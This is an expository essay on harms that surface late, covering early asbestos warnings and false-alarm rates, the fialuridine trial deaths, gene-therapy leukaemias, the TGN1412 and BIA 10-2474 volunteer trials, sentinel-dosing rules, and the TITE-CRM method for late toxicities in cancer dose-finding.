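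When a disease takes decades to appear, people also tend to see the healthy survivors and not the workers who died of it. When Gee visited British asbestos plants in the 1980s as a union safety adviser, workers pointed to pensioners who had spent twenty or thirty years there and still came to the annual party.

### Signals that came before the cancers

Because mesothelioma takes decades to appear, people had to rely on evidence that arrived sooner. Some of it came from the most heavily exposed workers, who usually fall ill first. Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reported injuries to asbestos workers' lungs in 1898. In 1899 Murray saw a 33-year-old man who had worked with asbestos for fourteen years, ten of them in an especially dusty room. The patient said that all nine others who worked there when he started had died at around thirty. No one checked his account, either then or after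 Murray told the 1906 inquiry about it. Also in 1906, a French inspector reported about fifty deaths among women in asbestos textile work. By 1918 American and Canadian insurers were refusing to cover asbestos workers.

These reports came 19 to 39 years after mining began at Thetford, and mesothelioma went unrecognised for another four decades. Stricter dust control to prevent asbestosis would also have prevented many of the cancers, which no one yet knew about. Acting on the nerve damage caused by thalidomide could similarly have prevented harm that nobody had foreseen.

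But an early disease can mislead people about a later one. HSE notes that it generally takes heavy exposure to cause serious asbestosis within a lifetime, so people may still develop mesothelioma from a workplace where nobody has asbestosis. British regulators made this mistake in 1969, when they introduced a dust limit that took no account of cancer. The limit was also poor for asbestosis, which Peto later estimated one worker in ten would develop. One London surgeon died of mesothelioma at 47 after using hospital tunnels with damaged pipe insulation as a student and trainee.

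Animal tests gave results quickly because rats and mice live only a few years. British officials later said that experiments with rats in 1911 had given them reasonable grounds for suspicion, and the Factory Department pressed for ventilation in the dustiest work. But inquiries in 1912 and 1917 found too little evidence to justify further action. By about 1949, the industry had two American reports of excess respiratory cancers in mice, but it did not publish them.

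Understanding how a material causes disease can reveal the danger before anyone falls ill, though for asbestos that understanding came late. Once researchers knew that long, thin, durable fibres were dangerous because of their shape, they could look for other materials with the same shape. In 1979 HSE predicted that substitutes with the same physical form would probably cause cancer, and the International Agency for Research on Cancer later confirmed this for some synthetic fibres. *Asbestos and disease genomics* describes experiments in which carbon nanotubes, placed directly in the pleural space, caused inflammation and genetic damage much as asbestos does. These experiments can't establish the risk to a worker who inhales a few nanotubes, but they are a good reason to keep nanotubes out of the air.

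The Netherlands banned asbestos in 1993. Gee and Greenberg cite a Dutch estimate that a ban in 1965, when most experts accepted the link with mesothelioma, would have led to about 34,000 fewer victims and saved 41 billion guilders in building and compensation costs. The Dutch government expected 52,600 victims between 1969 and 2030, so the earlier ban would have reduced the total by about 65%. Most of the remaining victims would have been people exposed before 1965.

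The estimate comes from a 1999 study for Greenpeace Netherlands, which had an interest in a high figure. A full account would also subtract what people gained from asbestos between 1965 and 1993. Asbestos insulated boilers and slowed fires, and in 1967 *The Lancet* argued that it could save more lives than it endangered. But American oil refineries had used mineral wool insulation since the 1940s, and substitutes existed for most uses by the 1970s, so much of the benefit was available without asbestos.

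### How often early warnings are false alarms

Deane's report looks prescient now because asbestos turned out to be deadly. Other inspectors and doctors have raised alarms about things that proved harmless, but those false alarms are left out of histories of disaster. Officials in 1898 had to judge Deane's warning without knowing whether it would prove right.

The European Environment Agency's study is open to this objection. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, acknowledge that every case in its first volume was a danger that regulators had missed. The editors had asked industry representatives for examples of needless precaution but received none they considered suitable. Hansen and Tickner then collected 88 cases that critics had called false alarms and judged that only four were: the feared American swine flu epidemic of 1976, saccharin, food irradiation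 and a maize disease. About a third of the 88 were real risks, and the evidence on another third was still unsettled.

Four out of 88 is not the share of all warnings that prove false, because Hansen and Tickner began with a list of disputed cases and had no count of all warnings. They also counted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had acted and scientists were highly confident that the risk did not exist. The supposed link between the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine and autism did not qualify, because no regulator had restricted the vaccine.

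Allan Mazur of Syracuse University came closer to a fair sample by using someone else's list of 31 public controversies about technology and health between 1948 and 1971. RFF's *Does the Media Raise False Alarms About Technological Risks?* names asbestos and thalidomide among the cases. Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review of Mazur's book, reports that 18 of the warnings were valid and 13 were not, which is a false-alarm rate of 42%. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 26% to 59%, and it might differ for warnings that never became public controversies.

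So the objection is serious. If 58% of warnings are valid, a precaution is worthwhile on average only when the harm it would prevent is at least 1.7 times its cost. Some precautions also do harm themselves. The response to swine flu, for example, led to several deaths. For asbestos in 1930, ventilation and enforcement would probably have met that standard easily, because a quarter of the workers examined were already ill. The case for a complete ban then is much weaker.

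Mazur also found that warnings from research at recognised scientific institutions were right more often than those from government officials or campaigners. That would have counted in favour of Doll's study and against the report of Deane, a government inspector. But officials could have checked Deane's warning without banning anything. Deane wrote that only reliable comparisons of death rates would be convincing proof, and that inspectors had neither the time nor the opportunity to collect them. Gee and Greenberg argue that long-term surveys of workers' health and dust exposure were possible even then. If the alarm had been false, a survey would have cost little and helped settle the matter.

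## Fialuridine: trials that ended before the harm appeared

Trials in volunteers are meant to catch harm before a drug reaches the public. A few patients take the drug for a short time under close observation, and doctors try a longer course only if the short one goes well. In trials of fialuridine, a drug against hepatitis B, patients first took it for two weeks, then for four weeks in the next trial, with mostly mild side effects. In March 1993 doctors at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) began a third trial, planned to last six months, which eventually included 15 patients. After thirteen weeks one was in hospital with liver failure. Seven patients developed liver failure in all, of whom five died and two were probably saved by liver transplants, according to the Institute of Medicine's *Review of the Fialuridine (FIAU) Clinical Trials* (1995), which the US government commissioned.

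Chronic hepatitis B can scar the liver and cause cancer. The only approved treatment, interferon, was given by injection and suppressed the virus in about a third of patients. Fialuridine could be taken by mouth, and it suppressed the virus more strongly than any drug tested before.

### Three trials, each longer than the last

| Trial | Patients | Daily dose, mg per kg | Length of treatment | Follow-up |
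|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1990–92 | 43 with HIV, 30 of them also with hepatitis B | 0.1 to 1.7 | 2 weeks | 4 weeks |
| 1992–93 | 24 with hepatitis B | 0.05 to 0.5 | 4 weeks | 6 months |
| 1993 | 15 with hepatitis B | 0.1 or 0.25 | 6 months planned, halted after 13 weeks | Cut short by the emergency |

In 1989 and 1990, before these trials, 12 patients with HIV took fiacitabine, which the body converts into fialuridine. Doctors hoped it would work against cytomegalovirus, a common infection in people with HIV, but it caused nausea and fatigue and had no visible effect on the virus. One man, who also had hepatitis B, took 1 mg per kg a day for 36 days and died of liver failure 11 weeks after his last dose.

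The first trial of fialuridine itself began as a search for the highest tolerable dose. Ten patients tolerated 1 mg per kg, but all three who tried 1.7 mg per kg felt sick or exhausted, so the doctors went no higher. They then gave the drug to patients with hepatitis B. Virus levels fell so sharply that the investigators agreed they had never seen a stronger effect, and they began testing lower doses that patients might tolerate for longer. Four patients whose virus had returned took a second two-week course. Three of them died within six months of their last dose, and the fourth was hospitalised with an inflamed pancreas. The Institute of Medicine found that the planned follow-up lasted only four weeks and that the investigators did not hear of one of the deaths until July 1993.

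In the four-week trial, doctors checked the results at each dose before testing the next. All 24 patients finished the course. The virus became undetectable in nine of them, but a year later it had returned in six, so longer treatment seemed the obvious remedy.

At the higher dose, the full 24-week course in the six-month trial came to 42 mg per kg, three times the most that anyone had taken in the four-week trial. The trial looked cautious because its daily doses were four to ten times lower than those in the early trials, but the course was six times as long as the previous one. Eleven of the 15 patients had also taken the drug before.

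### What happened in 1993

The first ten patients started between 23 March and 21 April, about three days apart on average. The doctors already knew them from the four-week trial, so enrolment was quick and lacked what the Institute of Medicine calls the "usual built-in delay for the observation of toxicity".

For eight weeks the side effects were fairly mild. After the ninth week they grew worse, and the doctors reduced the dose for four patients, three of whom later stopped taking the drug. On 22 June the investigators met a representative of Eli Lilly, the company developing the drug, and decided to continue for another week. Virus levels had fallen in every patient and become undetectable in six of the ten.

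Three days later a 42-year-old man went to an emergency room in Virginia with a failing liver and dangerously low blood pressure. He had stopped taking fialuridine 17 days earlier. The doctors recognised a pattern they had seen in one earlier patient and halted the trial within 12 hours.

The response came too late for six other patients, whose livers went on failing after they stopped the drug, though a response that fast would have prevented most of the harm from a bad software release. One man had no new complaints on 26 June and his liver was still working well, but he died on 16 July. The five patients who had started in June, and had taken the drug for less than a month, stayed well.

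If the doctors had started with two of the ten patients and waited about fourteen weeks before treating the other eight, there would have been a 93% chance that at least one of the two was among the seven who fell ill. If they had waited only eight weeks, they would have seen little besides falling virus levels. The Institute of Medicine later recommended that doctors planning long trials ask whether they know enough to enrol a large group at once. The interval between volunteers was also a central issue in two later drug trials.

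### Why the damage appeared late

Fialuridine resembles thymidine, one of the building blocks of DNA, and interferes when the virus copies its genes. It can also enter the DNA of mitochondria, the parts of a cell that produce most of its energy and have a few genes of their own. In laboratory experiments it blocked the enzyme that copies those genes. Liver samples from the patients were consistent with this. The Institute of Medicine reports that enzymes made partly from mitochondrial genes were damaged, while other mitochondrial enzymes, made from genes in the cell's nucleus, were close to normal. Cells that cannot produce energy in the normal way release lactic acid and fill with fat, and the doctors found both in the patients who died.

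This sort of damage builds up gradually because a cell can keep working for a while with the enzymes it already has. In *The utility of a differentiated preclinical liver model, HepaRG cells*, researchers could detect the mitochondrial damage in laboratory-grown liver cells only after two weeks of exposure.

The way fialuridine acts on DNA also helps explain why the harm continued after patients stopped taking it. Related drugs, such as the HIV drug AZT, end a DNA chain when they enter it. Fialuridine lets the chain continue, so the drug can remain inside the DNA and may leave the cell with defective mitochondrial genes. Fialuridine also stayed in the body longer than anyone had realised. An early test had put its half-life at one to four hours, but a more sensitive test, not available until mid-June 1993, put it at 28 to 30 hours.

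### Why animal tests missed it

Before the 1993 trial, researchers tested fialuridine in mice, rats, dogs and monkeys. Some mice received 150 mg per kg a day for six months, 600 times the higher dose in the trial. Large doses damaged the heart, kidneys and bone marrow, but the Institute of Medicine found nothing that pointed to fatal liver failure. After the deaths, Lilly gave rats about 2,000 times the human dose for ten weeks. Their mitochondria were enlarged, but every rat survived.

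Xu, Nishimura and colleagues (2014), in *Fialuridine Induces Acute Liver Failure in Chimeric TK-NOG Mice*, tested whether human liver cells made the difference, using mice whose livers were mostly transplanted human cells. Ordinary mice tolerated 400 mg per kg a day for two weeks. The mice with human liver cells were lethargic by the third day, and one of the 15 died before the researchers stopped on the fourth. Only the human parts of the liver were damaged. At 2.5 mg per kg, ten times the human dose, blood tests showed liver injury within two weeks. A likely reason is that human mitochondria have a protein that carries the drug into them, which rodent mitochondria lack according to *An Engineered Protein-Based Building Block (Albumin Methacryloyl)*.

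That can't be the whole explanation, because woodchucks are rodents too. In 1994 researchers at Cornell University gave 18 of them a daily dose just large enough to suppress the virus. They planned to treat the animals for twelve weeks. After four weeks they saw no effects they could attribute to the drug, but all 18 animals died or had to be put down between 78 and 111 days after the first dose.

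A year earlier, the same group had given woodchucks a 28-day course, which ended a week after the NIH trial began. Two treated animals died, but the researchers blamed a biopsy and an anaesthetic, and one untreated animal had similar fat in its liver. The treatment was too short to give a clear warning, even in a susceptible species.

### How doctors explained the earlier deaths

The FDA and the Institute of Medicine later disagreed about five deaths that occurred before the 1993 trial. An FDA task force listed all five as possible drug effects.

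| Patient | Explanation at the time | Institute of Medicine's view in 1995 |
|---|---|---|
| Man, 32, liver failure after fiacitabine | Existing illness or other drugs | Uncertain |
| Man, 33, liver failure after two courses | Existing illness, including several hepatitis viruses | Existing illness |
| Man, 45, pancreatitis after two courses | Didanosine, an HIV drug | Didanosine more likely, but fialuridine may have contributed |
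| Man, 38, liver failure after two courses | None, because the investigators did not know of the death | Existing liver disease |
| Man, 59, liver failure after the four-week trial | Gallbladder surgery | Fialuridine |

The 59-year-old had finished his 28 days of treatment on 2 September 1992. In October he felt tired and sick, and his feet went numb. Surgeons removed his gallbladder in November, against the advice of the NIH doctors, and found no gallstones. He died on 6 January 1993, four months after his last dose. A liver sample taken during the operation had looked much like his liver before treatment, but at autopsy the liver was full of fat. The change seemed to have followed the surgery, so the doctors suspected the operation or the anaesthetic.

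Six months of follow-up was long enough to record this death, but the doctors attributed it to the wrong cause. They were still uneasy about it, and they discussed it with the FDA and told each new patient about it, although they left the possibility of death out of the written consent form. The case helped them recognise the pattern in June, more than eight months after the man's first symptoms in October 1992.

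The usual blood test for liver damage was also misleading. Liver enzymes often rise temporarily when the body clears hepatitis B, which doctors call a flare. Eight of the nine patients whose virus became undetectable in the four-week trial had a flare, and the investigators took it as a good sign. In the 1993 trial, they set no enzyme limit for reducing the dose because they wanted to avoid ending a successful treatment early. A limit might not have helped much, because enzymes less than doubled on average in the seven patients with liver failure.

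Nerve damage was a better clue. Two patients in the four-week trial, including the man who died, developed numbness after they had stopped the drug. The other patient's numbness began about four months after he stopped, and the doctors suspected his past drinking, but they added nerve tests to the next trial. As with thalidomide, nerve damage was an early sign that the drug could do worse, and here it also showed that harm could begin months after the last dose.

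### Should the investigators have known?

The FDA's task force, which reported in November 1993, treated any threefold rise in liver enzymes, and any liver or pancreas problem within six months of treatment, as a possible effect of the drug. By this measure, 29% of the 79 patients in the earlier trials had worrying enzyme results. Public Citizen (1993), an American consumer group, quotes the task force's conclusion that the evidence should have "led to some understanding" of the danger. The investigators had considered each case separately, and no rule required the company to add them up. BioWorld reported that the task force wanted companies to presume the drug had caused such events unless they could make a compelling case otherwise.

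The Institute of Medicine rejected that presumption. People with AIDS or advanced liver disease often fall ill whatever they are taking, so most drugs for serious diseases would look dangerous if doctors blamed them for everything that went wrong over six months. The enzyme threshold also relied on a measure that barely changed in the patients who died. The Institute found no negligence and no information that should have averted the disaster. An NIH panel had already called the deaths "an unavoidable accident", according to BioCentury's *NIH's like-it-or-not views on FIAU* (1994).

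The Institute also checked whether the number of deaths would have indicated a problem. It assumed that 10% to 20% of the patients with HIV would die each year even without the drug. At those rates, two to four of the 43 patients in the two-week trial would die within six months, so three deaths were not unusual.

But all three patients who died were among the four who had taken a second course. If each of those four had a 5% to 10% chance of dying within six months, the probability that at least three would die is under 0.4%. This somewhat overstates the evidence, because the group was chosen after the fact and those four may have been sicker than the rest. The investigators also knew of only two of the deaths, and the probability of at least two is about 1% to 5%. Even so, the next trial was designed to give patients a second course, and a tally of deaths by number of courses would have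 been a good reason to start with fewer patients. The FDA had good reason to ask for cumulative reviews, which the Institute also supported, but a much weaker case for its enzyme threshold.

Public Citizen made the more serious accusation that Lilly had covered up abnormal liver results in healthy volunteers. In March 1993 Lilly gave small doses to 16 volunteers, and liver enzymes rose sharply in two of them. Neither had hepatitis B, so the rises could not have been flares of the disease. Public Citizen states that one volunteer spent four weeks in hospital and that Lilly did not tell the FDA until 27 July. The Institute replied that the man had no symptoms and had taken only 10 mg, while earlier patients had apparently tolerated more than 1,000 mg. The volunteers may have had a different reaction from the one that killed the patients. But if NIH doctors had heard about it in time, they would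 have had a reason to pause enrolment while most of the ten had taken little or none of the drug.

### Leukaemia after gene therapy for SCID-X1

A fourteen-week pause would have done the fialuridine patients little harm. Public Citizen cites a study in which 86% of people with this form of chronic hepatitis B were alive after five years. Boys with SCID-X1, an inherited disease that leaves them with almost no immune system, could not wait that long. Untreated, they usually die of infections in their first year or two. A bone-marrow transplant from a matched sibling usually cures them, but most have no such donor, and transplants from a half-matched parent fail more often.

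In 1999 Alain Fischer, Marina Cavazzana-Calvo and colleagues in Paris began treating such boys with gene therapy. They took bone-marrow cells from each child, used a modified virus to insert a working copy of the faulty gene, and returned the cells. Nine of the first ten boys gained a working immune system. In 2002, about two and a half years after treatment, one of them developed leukaemia, and a second case followed within months. By then the team had treated all ten. In both boys the virus had inserted itself near a gene called LMO2 and switched it on, which made the cells multiply. Hacein-Bey-Abina and colleagues reported in 2008 that four of the nine had developed leukaemia, 31 to 68 months after treatment, and that one had died.

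The first two boys to develop leukaemia were the fourth and fifth treated. If the doctors had treated one child at a time and watched each for three years, they would have treated the fourth boy after nine years, and the first leukaemia would have appeared more than eleven years into the trial. Waiting can harm the people who need the next step. Most boys who needed treatment in that time would have had to risk a half-matched transplant or die. Gene therapy was clearly better than no treatment, even with the leukaemias, though its advantage over a half-matched transplant was less certain.

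The Paris team and others later altered the virus to make it less likely to switch on neighbouring genes. In 2014 they reported that none of nine boys treated with the new version had developed leukaemia after 12 to 39 months. This was encouraging but weak evidence, since the earlier cases had taken at least 31 months to appear.

### Longer follow-up

After the fialuridine trials, the Institute of Medicine recommended at least six months of follow-up for any drug suspected of altering DNA. This standard would have lengthened follow-up in the two-week trial and might have revealed the missing death, but the four-week trial already met it. The Institute warned that longer follow-up makes causes harder to identify, because patients have more time to fall ill for other reasons. It also doubted that its recommendations would have prevented the deaths. In 1994 the FDA proposed new reporting rules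 based largely on its task force's findings, according to *Causality Assessment in Premarketing Drug Clinical Trials*.

Follow-up periods for gene therapy are much longer. In guidance issued in 2006 and revised in 2020, the FDA recommended following patients for 15 years if the treatment inserts genes permanently into their DNA. Doctors examine them at least once a year for the first five years, and after that can check on them by telephone or questionnaire. For treatments delivered by some viruses that rarely insert themselves into DNA, up to five years may be enough.

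Doctors can treat the next patient without waiting 15 years. Follow-up lets them treat illness early in people who have already had the therapy, and warn those who are still deciding. In 2024 researchers reported blood cancers in 7 of 67 boys who had received Skysona, a gene therapy for a fatal brain disease. The cancers appeared between 14 and 92 months after treatment. The FDA knew of three of them when it approved the therapy in September 2022, and later follow-up revealed the other four.

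## TGN1412 and BIA 10-2474: how long to wait between volunteers

Boys with SCID-X1 could not wait for treatment, but the first people to take a new drug are often healthy volunteers, who lose nothing by waiting. A longer gap between them makes the trial slower and more expensive for the company, and if the drug works, future patients get it later. In London in 2006 and in Rennes in 2016, doctors gave a new drug to a whole group of volunteers before the first serious harm appeared.

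### TGN1412: ten minutes between men

TGN1412 was an antibody that stimulated T cells, a type of white blood cell. Its developer, TeGenero, expected it to act mainly on the T cells that restrain the immune system. On 13 March 2006, staff at a private trials unit gave eight men infusions ten minutes apart, starting at 08:00. Six men received the drug and two received a placebo.

Suntharalingam, Perry and colleagues (2006) report in *Cytokine Storm in a Phase 1 Trial of the Anti-CD28 Monoclonal Antibody* that five of the six men developed severe headaches 50 to 90 minutes after their infusions, and all six had back pain within 95 minutes. Their blood pressure fell after about four hours. Within 16 hours all six were critically ill, with damaged lungs and failing kidneys, because the drug had triggered a massive release of cytokines, the signals that cause inflammation. All six survived, though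 two needed intensive organ support, one for 8 days and the other for 16.

The first man could not have had a headache before 08:50, and by then only two of the six had yet to receive the drug. The last received it at 09:00. Symptoms took about an hour to appear and the infusions were ten minutes apart, so there was time for six more infusions after the first.

With a two-hour gap, doctors would have seen the headache and back pain, but they might have dismissed these because people on placebo get headaches too. After five hours they could hardly have missed the fall in blood pressure, and after a day the first man was in intensive care. A one-day gap would therefore have protected five of the six men, though no gap could have protected the first.

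The Royal Statistical Society's *Report of the Working Party on Statistical Issues in First-in-Man studies* (2007) found that TeGenero had data that could have helped it choose a gap. In monkeys, two cytokines had peaked two hours after the dose and another after 24 hours. The ethics committee received a letter on TeGenero's notepaper that described the risk of a cytokine reaction as low but not zero. Neither the committee nor the British regulator's medical assessor questioned the ten-minute interval.

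Blood tests could not have given a quick warning because the laboratory was off site, and the doctors treating the men did not have the results as their condition worsened. The Royal Statistical Society recommended that trial plans state how long results will take, because if the wait between volunteers depends on a test, it has to include the laboratory's time.

It also suggested waiting at least until the drug reaches its highest concentration in the blood or has its greatest effect. For TGN1412, only waiting for the greatest effect would have worked, because each infusion took three to six minutes and the concentration probably peaked soon afterwards, well before anyone felt ill.

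TeGenero had planned to wait 14 days before giving the next group a higher dose, about 2,000 times as long as the wait between one man's dose and the next. The Royal Statistical Society saw no compelling reason to treat the men together except speed, cost, convenience and more uniform measurements. A 2005 textbook had recommended long enough gaps between volunteers, but it also advised treating groups together on scheduled days to save time.

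Waiting a day between volunteers would have added little time to the trial. The plan had four dose groups, with 42 days between the first group and the last. If one man on the drug and one on placebo had been dosed a day before the rest in every group, the trial would have taken four days longer. Treating all the men in pairs, with a day between pairs, would have meant six pairs and five extra days per group, or 20 extra days in all.

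Treating six men at once added little evidence that the drug was harmful. All six on the drug fell ill and neither man on placebo did. By a standard statistical test, this would happen by chance about 3.6% of the time. The Royal Statistical Society points out that people were convinced by the timing of the reactions and because such reactions almost never occur on placebo, not by this probability. Both reasons would have applied if only one man had been treated.

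### BIA 10-2474: illness on the fifth day

The Portuguese company Bial developed BIA 10-2474 as a drug for pain and mood disorders. It blocks FAAH, an enzyme that breaks down the body's own cannabis-like substances. Biotrial, a contractor in Rennes, first tested single doses in volunteers, then daily doses for ten days, with a higher dose for each new group. At the lowest single dose, Biotrial gave one volunteer the drug and another a placebo 24 hours before dosing the others. It did not repeat this precaution in any later group.

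On 6 January 2016 eight men began a course of daily doses, with six of them taking 50 mg of the drug a day. CenterWatch's *Disclosures bring continued focus to Bial trial* reports that the previous group had finished 19 days earlier. On the evening of 10 January, the fifth day, one man went to hospital with stroke-like symptoms, and by the next morning he was in a coma.

Biotrial did not at first think the drug could be the cause, and its staff gave the other seven volunteers a sixth dose that morning without waiting for the man's brain scan. The scan showed bleeding and dead tissue deep in the brain, and the man later died. Bial and Biotrial stopped the trial after the scan, but by 15 January the other five men on the drug were also in hospital, according to CenterWatch's *Trial volunteer death throws spotlight on disclosure*.

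| | TGN1412 | BIA 10-2474 |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between volunteers | 10 minutes | None |
| Gap between dose groups | 14 days planned | 19 days |
| First symptoms | 50 to 95 minutes after a single dose | Fifth day of daily doses |
| Gap needed to reveal clear harm in the first volunteer | About 5 hours | About 5 days |

A one-day gap between the first man and the rest would have protected five men in London, but it would have revealed nothing at 50 mg in Rennes. A five-day gap might have protected the other five in Rennes, but only if the first man was one of those who fell ill. HealthDay (2016) summarises a medical report on four of the six men in Rennes, three of whom developed a rapidly worsening illness that began on the fifth day. If three in four is the true rate, starting with one man would have had a 75% chance of revealing the danger, and starting with two would have had a 94% chance.

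The gap between dose groups was nearly four times the latency, but doctors still had no warning. The previous group had taken a lower dose, and the brain damage apparently required a higher one. No matter how long doctors wait after a harmless dose, they may not learn that the next one is dangerous.

Experience with similar drugs was also misleading, since hundreds of people had taken other FAAH inhibitors without this kind of harm. After the accident, companies stopped all trials of FAAH inhibitors. *Targeting the Endocannabinoid System in the Treatment of Posttraumatic Stress Disorder* reports that American and European regulators took nearly 18 months to conclude that the damage was specific to BIA 10-2474 and did not come from blocking FAAH. The pause delayed trials of other FAAH inhibitors for post-traumatic stress.

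The clearest mistake was giving the dose on the morning of 11 January. Medical Xpress' *'Major shortcomings' in French drug trial death lab* (2016) reports that France's social affairs inspectorate criticised Biotrial for this and for not keeping itself informed about the man in hospital. According to Outsourcing-Pharma's *Biotrial criticised over fatal Phase I study by France's social affairs inspectorate* (2016), the companies also waited until 14 January to tell the authorities.

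A few hours' pause would have spared five men a sixth dose of the drug. They might still have fallen ill, because they had already taken five doses, and some fialuridine patients got worse after they stopped taking that drug. But strokes are rare in men healthy enough to join such a trial, so Biotrial had good reason to suspect the drug, and missing one day's dose would have harmed no one.

### The rules on gaps and stopping

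After the TGN1412 trial, the British government appointed an expert group under Gordon Duff. According to CORDIS, the European Union's research information service, the group's main advice for trials of novel, riskier drugs was to give the first dose to one person and leave time for any reaction to develop. European regulators issued their first guideline on the subject in 2007 and revised it after the death in Rennes.

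The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on strategies to identify and mitigate risks* (2017) took effect on 1 February 2018, and the agency's page *Strategies to identify and mitigate risks for first-in-human and early clinical trials* still lists it as the current version. It calls for sentinel dosing in every group, in which one person receives the drug before the others. One person may receive a placebo at the same time. A company that wants to skip this step must give a scientific reason.

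The guideline does not fix the length of the gap, which depends on how the drug behaves in the body and how much is still uncertain. For example, *Single-ascending and multiple-ascending dose study of the pharmacokinetics, safety, and tolerability*, a report on a recent trial of the antibiotic BV100, describes two people going first in each single-dose group, followed by a safety review of up to 48 hours of data.

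A 48-hour wait after the first volunteer would have been ample for TGN1412, but for BIA 10-2474 it would at best have reduced the harm. If one man had started two days before the others, they would still have taken three doses by the evening he fell ill. The guideline requires only that the first person be one dose ahead, so for a drug taken daily the company has to decide whether to let that person take more of the course before the others start.

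Before a new group starts on a higher dose, doctors have to review the previous group's results. The European Medicines Agency also wants them to look again at all earlier groups, because harm may appear after the decision to raise the dose. It gives the example of a trial that requires 48 hours of data and has a serious event on day seven. A company may extend the review period in response to new data, but it needs approval to shorten the period.

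Stopping rules set out in advance what will halt a trial. In healthy volunteers, dosing has to stop if the drug is at least a possible cause of one serious reaction, or of two reactions in the same group that are severe but don't meet the definition of serious. Biotrial initially thought the drug was not a possible cause, and doctors who made the same mistake under the new rule could still continue dosing. A safer rule would halt dosing after any serious illness, whatever the suspected cause, until someone has investigated. The guideline comes close to this in one respect, because if a safety problem emerges, the company has to tell investigators and participants before the next planned dose.

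How much delay is worth accepting depends on how rare these disasters are. RAPS (2016), a professional body for regulatory specialists, reports about 14,700 early-stage trials with 305,000 participants in the European Union since 2005, with only one severe incident besides the one in Rennes. An extra week in each trial would have added about 280 years of trial time in total. But many of the trials tested drugs that people had already taken, so they would not have needed the extra week. The case for a long gap is much stronger for a drug that acts in a new way, as TGN1412 did.

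### Late toxicities in cancer trials

Early trials of cancer drugs usually enrol patients rather than healthy volunteers, and doctors expect some of them to suffer serious side effects. They look for the maximum tolerated dose, the dose at which the risk of a dose-limiting toxicity is closest to a chosen target, such as 25%. For someone with advanced cancer, a dose that is too low may be as bad as one that is too high, and a place in the trial next year may come too late. The European Medicines Agency considers it inappropriate to look for the maximum tolerated dose in healthy volunteers.

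Older trial designs assumed that serious side effects would appear quickly. *Adaptive Weighting for Time-to-Event Continual Reassessment Method* (2026) explains that drugs acting on the immune system, targeted drugs and new combinations may cause serious side effects weeks or months after treatment begins. Radiotherapy can also cause late side effects. *Study protocols of three parallel phase 1 trials combining radical radiotherapy* describes a lung cancer trial of radiotherapy with the drug olaparib. The trial's doctors changed to a new statistical design partway through so that they could count late toxicities.

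In the trials that Chen and colleagues cite, 57% of severe toxicities came after the first treatment cycle. At that rate, a dose that caused severe toxicity in 25% of patients during the first cycle would eventually cause it in about 58%. Underestimating this risk matters beyond the trial because, as *Statistical Frameworks for Oncology Dose-Finding Designs with Late-Onset Toxicities* (2020) points out, doctors may go on to give the selected dose to thousands of patients in later trials.

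### Counting patients who are still under observation

The continual reassessment method, which dates from 1990, updates the estimated risk of each dose as results come in. In its original form, it needs each patient's final outcome before it can choose the next dose. In 2000 Ying Kuen Cheung and Rick Chappell extended it to patients who are still under observation, in a version called the time-to-event continual reassessment method (TITE-CRM).

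A patient who has gone a time *u* without toxicity, out of a full observation window *T*, counts with weight

w = u/T

A patient who has had a toxicity counts fully, with *w* = 1. As in Chen and colleagues' formula, the reasoning is that if a toxicity is equally likely at any moment in the window, a patient whose total risk is *F* has a risk *wF* of having one by time *u*.

Barnett, Boix and colleagues (2021), in *Dose Finding Studies for Therapies with Late-Onset Toxicities*, give a common form of the model. Before the trial, doctors guess the probability of toxicity at each dose. If *d* is that guess, the model's estimate is

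F(d, β) = d^exp(β)

When β is zero, the estimates equal the guesses. A negative β raises the estimated risk at every dose, and a positive one lowers it. The likelihood of what has happened so far is the product, over all patients, of

[wF(d, β)]^y × [1 − wF(d, β)]^(1−y)

where *y* is 1 for a patient who has had a toxicity and 0 for one who has not. The method combines this with a prior distribution for β, then gives the next patient the dose whose estimated risk is closest to the target.

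Suppose there are three doses, with initial guesses of 5%, 12% and 25%. The target is 25% and the window is six months. Four patients have started on the middle dose:

| Patient | Time observed | Toxicity | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Fell ill in month 5 | Yes | 1 |
| B | 6 months | No | 1 |
| C | 3 months | No | 0.5 |
| D | 1.5 months | No | 0.25 |

If *p* is the risk at the middle dose, the likelihood is

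p(1 − p)(1 − 0.5p)(1 − 0.25p)

If we leave out the prior to keep the arithmetic short, this is highest when *p* is about 39%. That makes exp(β) 0.44, so the estimated risk is 27% at the low dose and 54% at the high dose. The next patient gets the low dose.

| Treatment of C and D | Risk at low dose | Risk at middle dose | Next dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | 38% | 50% | Low |
| Weighted | 27% | 39% | Low |
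| Counted as safe | 14% | 25% | Middle |

If C and D complete the six months without harm, their weights rise to 1, the estimate for the middle dose falls to 25%, and the doctors can return to that dose. In the meantime, the doctors have treated new patients at a lower dose instead of closing the trial to them.

### What the method saves and what it risks

With 24 patients, one arriving each month, and a six-month window, a trial that never pauses takes 29 months. If doctors treat patients in groups of three and wait for every outcome before starting the next group, the trial takes 64 months. If they treat one patient at a time, it takes 144. In the pancreatic cancer trial that Yin and colleagues reconstructed, waiting would also have more than doubled the length.

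Patients who enrol before a late toxicity appears bear the risk. If the first patient falls ill after four and a half months, four more have already started in the trial that never pauses, and some may be on a higher dose because the early months looked safe. If the trial instead enrols patients in groups of three and waits the full period between groups, only two others have started.

Barnett and colleagues used computer simulations to compare eight trial designs for handling late toxicities, first with few stopping rules and then with the full set that a real trial would use. The two best at finding the right dose without greatly lengthening the trial were a modified TITE-CRM and a design that used a different statistical model for toxicities known only to have occurred within a certain interval. In general, designs that modelled risk throughout the trial did better than those that relied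 on simpler rules.

These results support continuous enrolment for patients who may benefit from the treatment, but they are a poor argument for it in healthy volunteers, because preventing one death matters more than saving several months.

### Choosing the window before the latency is known

TITE-CRM depends on an assumption about when harm appears. If the toxicity in the example never occurs before the fourth month, the lack of toxicity in C and D so far is no evidence that the dose is safe. The best estimate for the middle dose is then 50%, but the formula still gives 39%. *Escalation with Overdose Control Using Time to Toxicity* notes that early and late toxicities contribute the same information, which is another weakness of the weighting. Patient A's illness in month 5 counts the same as one in the first week would, though the later illness should make doctors more cautious about C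 and D.

Doctors can change the weights if they expect a different pattern of harm. *Implementing the time-to-event continual reassessment method in the presence of partial orders* describes a head and neck cancer trial of radiotherapy with the drug AZD6738. Its window is 52 weeks, but a patient counts 60% after 8 weeks and 80% after 12, compared with 15% and 23% under the simple formula, because the doctors expected most of the harm to come early. If the harm were spread evenly over the year, they would be giving a patient at 8 weeks four times the weight they should.

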